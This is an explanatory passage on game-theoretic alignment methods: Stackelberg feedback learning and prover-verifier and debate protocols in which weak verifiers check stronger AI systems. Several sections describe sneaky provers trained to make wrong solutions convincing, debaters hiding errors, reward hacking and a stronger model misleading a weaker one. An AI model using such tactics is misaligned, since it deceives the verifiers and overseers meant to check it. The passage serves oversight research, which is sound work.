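*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) has one policy write an answer and a second policy see it and try to improve on it. The diagram therefore has an ordinary observation edge between them, and the order does not depend on speed. Each policy's objective is for people to prefer its own answer. Suppose that two thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever answer the leader writes, the follower can write one that two thirds of people prefer to it. In simultaneous play,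 each side would win half the time.

Pásztor and colleagues trained a single small model to play both leader and follower. A preference model rated the leader's answers above the original model's 73% of the time, and the follower's 80% of the time. It rated the follower's answer above the leader's in 60.5% of cases, as one would expect when following is never worse. They weighted the follower's part of the training objective five times as heavily as the leader's. Equal weights made the follower worse, and a ratio of ten made both worse, so a larger gap in learning rates is not always better.

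### Similar speeds

If both sides update at similar speeds, neither has time to settle on a best reply before the other changes. Garrido-Merchán treats equal update rates as simultaneous play, whose solution can differ from that of either leader–follower game, as in the regression with effort costs. The learners may not reach that solution. In one of his examples, agent 1 chooses a number x and receives a payoff of xy, while agent 2 chooses y and receives −xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If x and y both start at 0.5 and each agent repeatedly takes a small step that would raise its own payoff, the distance from (x, y) to the equilibrium grows from 0.71 to 0.91 in 50 rounds.

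If agent 1 instead anticipates agent 2's next step when choosing its own, the distance falls to 0.50. Both agents still update equally often, so an agent can partly lead by anticipating the other's reaction as well as by moving slowly. Some methods for training language models use this. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens (2026)* describes SPAC, a 2024 method that keeps the language model as leader and the reward model as follower but updates both on a single timescale.

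A frozen model is a leader only while it stays frozen. If developers patch the reward model whenever they notice reward hacking, the language model trains against a series of reward models, and the designer's original choice no longer determines the outcome. Garrido-Merchán writes that "a leader that can be retrained is not committed". One open problem he lists is how to make commitments credible when the leader is itself a learning algorithm.

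## A prover and a verifier: which of them should commit first

A reward model commits its designer to one way of scoring answers for as long as it stays frozen. A verifier that checks the work of a more capable AI system can make a similar commitment. In a prover–verifier game, a prover sends a message in support of a claim, and a verifier then accepts or rejects the claim. The prover's goal is to have the claim accepted whether or not it is true, and the verifier's goal is to judge it correctly. The verifier is trustworthy but cannot solve the problem without the prover, which is powerful but untrustworthy.

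Let X be the problem, M the prover's message and D the verifier's decision. The arrows are

X → M → D ← X

The verifier sees the message in every version of the game, so the order of the actions never changes. The versions differ in rule observation, meaning which side sees the other's decision rule before choosing its own. The prover's rule matters to a verifier that cannot fully check a message, just as an opponent's betting habits matter to a card player.

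### Completeness and soundness

Suppose the prover claims that a large number is composite, meaning it is the product of smaller whole numbers. The prover can send one of those smaller numbers, and the verifier can divide by it. For 8,051, the message "83" proves the claim, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. If the number is prime, no message passes the test.

A verifier's rule is complete if some prover can always get a true claim accepted, and sound if no prover can get a false one accepted. Dividing by the proposed factor is both complete and sound. A rule that accepts every claim is complete but not sound, and the reverse holds for a rule that rejects every claim.

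Soundness must hold against every prover, including one that has studied the verifier's rule. This suggests that the verifier should lead, because a leader chooses its rule with the follower's best reply in mind.

### Eight orders of play

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, compared eight orders of play. They varied which side chooses its rule first and when the players learn the problem. The prover always argues for "yes", and the verifier states a probability that "yes" is right. Their losses are

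verifier's loss = average of −log₂(probability given to the right answer)

prover's loss = average of −log₂(probability given to "yes")

Anil and colleagues assume that the verifier has a sound and complete rule available, then ask whether the equilibria of each game match the sound and complete protocols.

| Order of play | Is every sound and complete protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | What can go wrong |
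|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier chooses first, before learning the problem | yes | yes | nothing |
| Both choose at once, before learning the problem | yes | no | the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover chooses first, then the verifier, then both learn the problem | no | no | the prover sends uninformative messages |
| Verifier learns the problem before choosing (four orders) | no | no | the verifier picks a constant answer |

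The last row reflects the fact that the definition of an equilibrium doesn't include how hard it is to find the right rule. If the verifier knows the problem when it chooses its rule, "always accept" is optimal for a true claim and "always reject" for a false one, though neither rule involves any checking.

In the first row, the verifier can commit to a sound and complete rule. The prover then does best by sending valid proofs of true claims, since nothing it sends can get a false one accepted. The verifier's loss is zero, and any unsound or incomplete rule would give it a positive loss, so it never prefers one.

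The verifier has no reason to abandon this rule once the prover has replied, unlike the inspector in the audit game, who would like to announce an audit rate and then skip the audits. The good outcome is therefore also a Nash equilibrium of simultaneous play, and the verifier's commitment is useful because it rules out the bad equilibria.

### Why a leading prover hides the truth

Anil and colleagues give a small counterexample for the prover-first order. Half of all claims are true. The prover can send "1" for true claims and "0" for false ones, or send "2" every time. To avoid infinite losses, suppose also that the verifier's probabilities must lie between 1% and 99%.

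If the prover leads by committing to the informative rule, the verifier answers 99% after "1" and 1% after "0". The prover's loss is tiny for true claims but 6.6 for false ones, an average of 3.3. If the prover instead commits to sending "2" every time, the verifier can do no better than answer 50%, and the prover's loss is only 1, so it prefers to reveal nothing.

| Who leads | Prover's messages | Verifier's loss | Prover's loss |
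|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | informative | 0.01 | 3.3 |
| Prover | always "2" | 1 | 1 |
| Nobody | either of these | 0.01 or 1 | 3.3 or 1 |

When the verifier leads, it commits to answering 99% after "1" and 1% after anything else. A prover that sent "2" every time would then have a loss of 6.6, so it sends proofs when it has them. (Without the limits of 1% and 99%, both of the prover's rules would give it an infinite loss, and it would be indifferent between them.)

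The result for a leading prover follows from averaging. A verifier whose probabilities match the evidence answers 50% on average, however much the messages reveal. Informative messages raise its confidence in some claims only by lowering it in others, and the logarithm falls more for the low values than it rises for the high ones.

Letting the prover commit first is still a problem if the verifier can only accept or reject. Suppose 40% of claims are true and the prover wants as many acceptances as possible. It can commit to sending the message "2" for every true claim and for two thirds of the false ones. A claim that comes with "2" is then equally likely to be true or false, so under the usual tie-breaking convention the verifier accepts it. The verifier ends up accepting 80% of claims and is right 60% of the time, the same as if it had rejected every claim without reading the messages.

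### Early experiments

Anil and colleagues tested the idea in 2021 with small neural networks. In one task, each image was a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares containing one red or blue plus sign. The prover always argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only part of the image, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. The prover learned to send the position of a blue plus when there was one, and otherwise the position of the most convincing patch it could find. The verifier learned to look there and judge for itself.

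To test soundness, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and trained the prover further, then used an optimiser to search directly for messages that would fool the verifier. The verifier still accepted the true claims and rejected all or nearly all of the false ones. By contrast, a verifier trained with a cooperative prover accepted every false claim. The plus-sign results come from the best moment in the best of four training runs, so they show that such a protocol can emerge but not how reliably it does.

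### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the game to language models from the GPT-4 family that solve grade-school mathematics problems. Here the prover chooses the answer as well as the argument for it. One model is instructed to act either as a helpful prover, which is rewarded for correct and convincing solutions, or as a sneaky prover, which is rewarded for incorrect and convincing ones. The verifier, a much smaller model, scores each solution without being told which role produced it.

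Kirchner and colleagues prove that the equilibria in which the verifier leads are exactly the sound and complete protocols, provided that the provers can use any deterministic rule. In each round of training, a fresh verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using samples from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against that verifier, whose weights stay fixed.

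Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing errors. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers against each verifier. After the first round, no attacker managed within 8,000 training steps to break a verifier that had 1/100 of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with 1/1000 of the prover's power remained vulnerable to some attacks until round four.

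The purpose was to make solutions easier for people to check. Seventy-five contractors judged solutions, with up to 45 seconds for each one, and the researchers had 15,983 judgements after excluding four contractors who did no better than chance. When a prover trained only for correct answers, its solutions became hard to follow, and the contractors grew slower and less accurate. With the helpful prover, their speed and accuracy improved from round to round, and by the end its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder to catch is weaker, because it comes from a pilot study whose design may have let fatigue or practice affect the results.

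Kirchner and colleagues got their best results with a reward that did not meet the theorem's condition. The theorem requires every solution that suits the prover's role to receive a higher reward than every solution that does not. When the reward came close to meeting this condition, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so a verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. The reward that worked best gave the same penalty to every solution with a below-average score, whether or not it suited the role.

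The 2026 paper *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* uses the verifier-first order in an idealised model of a related system. One language model commits to a threshold for accepting evidence, and then two others search for evidence.

### Getting the answer first and the proof second

Making the prover's solutions legible reduced its accuracy. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy on Kirchner and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. To address this, they divide the work between a solver and a translator. The solver is trained only for correctness and then kept fixed. The translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that the verifier can check, and must keep the same answer. A sneaky translator,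 which has access to the right answer, tries to make a wrong one convincing.

Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier leads, the equilibria are those in which the verifier's rule is sound and complete and the translator always keeps the solver's answer. They tested the method with a solver and translator of 7 billion parameters and a verifier of 1.5 billion.

| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
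|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator therefore preserved the solver's accuracy almost exactly. It also passed on the solver's mistakes, so the verifier still had to reject 43% of the answers. Kim and Lee judged legibility only by looking at samples, and ran no study with people. They add that the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. The gap between 22.3% and 56.9% probably overstates the benefit of separating the two jobs.

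### Tolerating errors and questioning several provers

Language models cannot be perfectly sound or complete. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, call a protocol valid if its worst-case error rates on true claims and on false claims add up to less than 1. They show that equilibria and good protocols no longer match once the verifier may make errors.

In one example, a verifier accepts every true claim from an honest prover and accepts a false claim with probability at most 5/8, whatever the prover does. This protocol is valid but not an equilibrium, because the prover can change its messages to raise the chance that one false claim is accepted from 3/8 to 5/8.

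An equilibrium may also fail to be valid, because the losses in the original game are averages. Suppose one rule accepts 30% of false claims whatever the problem, while another makes no mistakes except on one problem in a thousand, where a prover can always fool it. The second rule has a much lower average error, but it gives no protection on that one problem. (Hammond and Adam-Day's own example for this point contains a slip, since it assumes that the verifier rejects a message that all its available rules accept.)

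They replace the averages with worst cases:

verifier's loss = worst error on true claims + worst error on false claims

prover's loss = worst error on true claims − worst error on false claims

They also let the two sides exchange many messages. With these changes, they prove that a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier leads. The approximation is loose. If the best protocol's errors add up to 0.1, any reply that brings the prover within 0.9 of its lowest possible loss counts as good enough. The verifier's rule qualifies if its two errors add up to less than 1 against the worst of those replies.

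In a conversation, the verifier can ask unpredictable questions. To check whether two networks have the same structure, for example, it can pick a random node in one and ask the prover for the matching node in the other. In theory, a prover who sends one message can establish only claims with short, checkable proofs. With many messages, the verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

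Adding a second prover extends the range further. The provers may agree on a plan and share a random signal beforehand, but they cannot communicate during questioning, so the verifier can compare their answers. Leadership results often fail with three players, but this one still holds if the provers' joint reply is allowed to be a correlated equilibrium, in which both act on the shared signal.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested the protocols on Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug. GPT-4o acted as prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini as verifier. The multi-message protocols, with one or two provers, improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. A later change to the training method made the lone verifier much more accurate too, so part of that gain may reflect a poorly trained baseline.

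### A debate in which the prover leads

In some games the prover should commit first. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study debates between two AI systems about questions too hard for a human judge. One debater breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the debate continues on one of these until it reaches a claim the judge can settle.

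A dishonest debater can exploit this by hiding an error where nobody can find it. Suppose the debater claims that a product of two huge primes is itself prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can tell from a standard test that the number is composite, so one of the ten claims must be false, but finding out which would mean factoring the number.

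In prover–estimator debate, the opponent does not have to find the error. The prover splits the argument into claims, and the estimator assigns them probabilities. The prover then picks one claim to pursue and says whether its probability is too high or too low. Apart from a scaling factor, the prover's reward in each round is

s × (outcome − estimate)

where s is 1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high". The outcome is 1 or 0. It comes from the estimator's probabilities for the next set of claims, or from the human judge in the last round. The estimator receives the opposite amount.

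If the estimator gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true, a prover that cannot tell which one is false gains nothing on average. When it says "too low", it wins 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' soundness proof requires the prover to commit first. It must show that for every prover, some estimator with only moderately more computing power can give estimates that the prover can't tell from the truth. They construct this estimator from the prover's strategy. They start with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers, then look for a way the prover could tell the estimates from the truth and correct the estimates to remove it. They repeat this until no such way remains. The construction works only if the prover's strategy stays fixed. If the estimator had to commit first, a prover could look for errors in its particular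 estimates.

Nobody could carry out this construction in practice, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The construction does show that a suitable estimator exists, and it gives an upper bound on the estimator's size. This bound grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. That factor is 128 for two claims and about 10 billion for ten, so each round must have few claims.

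The order causes no difficulty for completeness, because an honest prover can follow a strategy that succeeds against any estimator, however powerful. The prover does need a stable argument, meaning that if each part's probability is off by at most ε, the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most ρε. For example, ρ is 4 for a claim that most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do, and 10 for an argument whose ten steps must all be right.

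With d rounds after the opening one, an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For three rounds, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, so long chains of reasoning give a weak training signal. If the prover can find only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject a correct answer, but it does not start to reward wrong ones. (The 2026 version corrects an error in how an earlier preprint defined stability.)

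Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that when the prover leads, it answers almost all questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium, as long as it can answer the smaller claims and its arguments are almost always stable. In Anil and colleagues' game, a leading prover hides the truth because its payoff depends only on how strongly the verifier believes "yes". In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate, the prover also earns a reward at the start for agreeing with the estimator, whose probabilities it cannot tell from the truth. The prover therefore gains by being right, and the estimator needs to adapt to it. The best leader differs between the two games because they reward the prover for different things.

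### Does training reach the intended equilibrium?

None of these results guarantees that training will find the equilibrium, as Kirchner and colleagues state for neural networks. The training schedules also differ in which side can adapt.

| Work | Intended leader | Training schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues | verifier | five verifier updates per prover update in one task, at least one prover update per verifier update in the other |
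| Kirchner and colleagues | verifier | new verifier each round, then long training of the prover against it |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | verifier | theory has the prover learn faster, but the experiments do not use the full method |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | prover | advice to update the estimator several times per prover update, with no experiment |

Anil and colleagues' first schedule works because the prover does not anticipate the verifier's reply. It looks wrong if the slower side leads, because it makes the verifier the faster side and so would make the prover the leader. Suppose that in the three-message example the prover sends "1" for half of the true claims and "2" for everything else. The verifier gives a claim a probability of 1/3 after "2", and the prover's loss is 1.19. If the prover sends "1" for 60% of true claims, its loss falls to 1.11 as long as the verifier's rule stays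 the same. Once the verifier adapts, it lowers the probability it gives a claim after "2", and the prover's loss rises to 1.27.

Ordinary gradient descent responds to the fall but not to the later rise. Anil and colleagues prove that it leads the prover to send proofs for all true claims if the verifier learns much faster than the prover. A prover that takes the verifier's reply into account moves in the opposite direction and ends up sending "2" every time. A side that updates slowly is therefore the leader only if it learns from what happens after the other side adapts. Training a prover to maximise acceptance over many versions of the verifier could bring back the bad equilibrium.

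In Kirchner and colleagues' schedule, the verifier is only partly a leader. The prover replies to a fixed verifier, but each new verifier is trained on past provers, without accounting for the next prover's response. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a verifier update that includes the prover's likely reaction, but computing it exactly is impractical for large models. Anil and colleagues and Kirchner and colleagues both froze the final verifier and trained new attackers against it, which tests soundness more directly than the training schedule can.

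### What the verifier must be able to do

Moving first helps a verifier only if it has a good rule to commit to. The theorems for perfect protocols assume that such a rule exists, and Hammond and Adam-Day assume that a valid protocol exists. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, training worked when the verifier had between 1/1000 and about 1/60 of the prover's computing power. When it had only 1/10,000, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes more easily. Kirchner and colleagues cannot rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases.

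*Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar limit for a language model that questions a prover over several rounds. In theory, more rounds make both kinds of error exponentially rarer, as long as the verifier can confirm good answers and spot bad ones. A model near the limit of its knowledge may reject sound arguments or miss flawed ones. The paper's strong experimental results came from chemistry and physics questions, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the prover.

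*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested how often a stronger model could mislead a weaker one. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 argued for a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 decided whether to accept it. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence. These rates apply only to those two sets of instructions. Sonnet was not trained against Haiku, and a prover that was might succeed more often. Soundness has to hold against that prover too.
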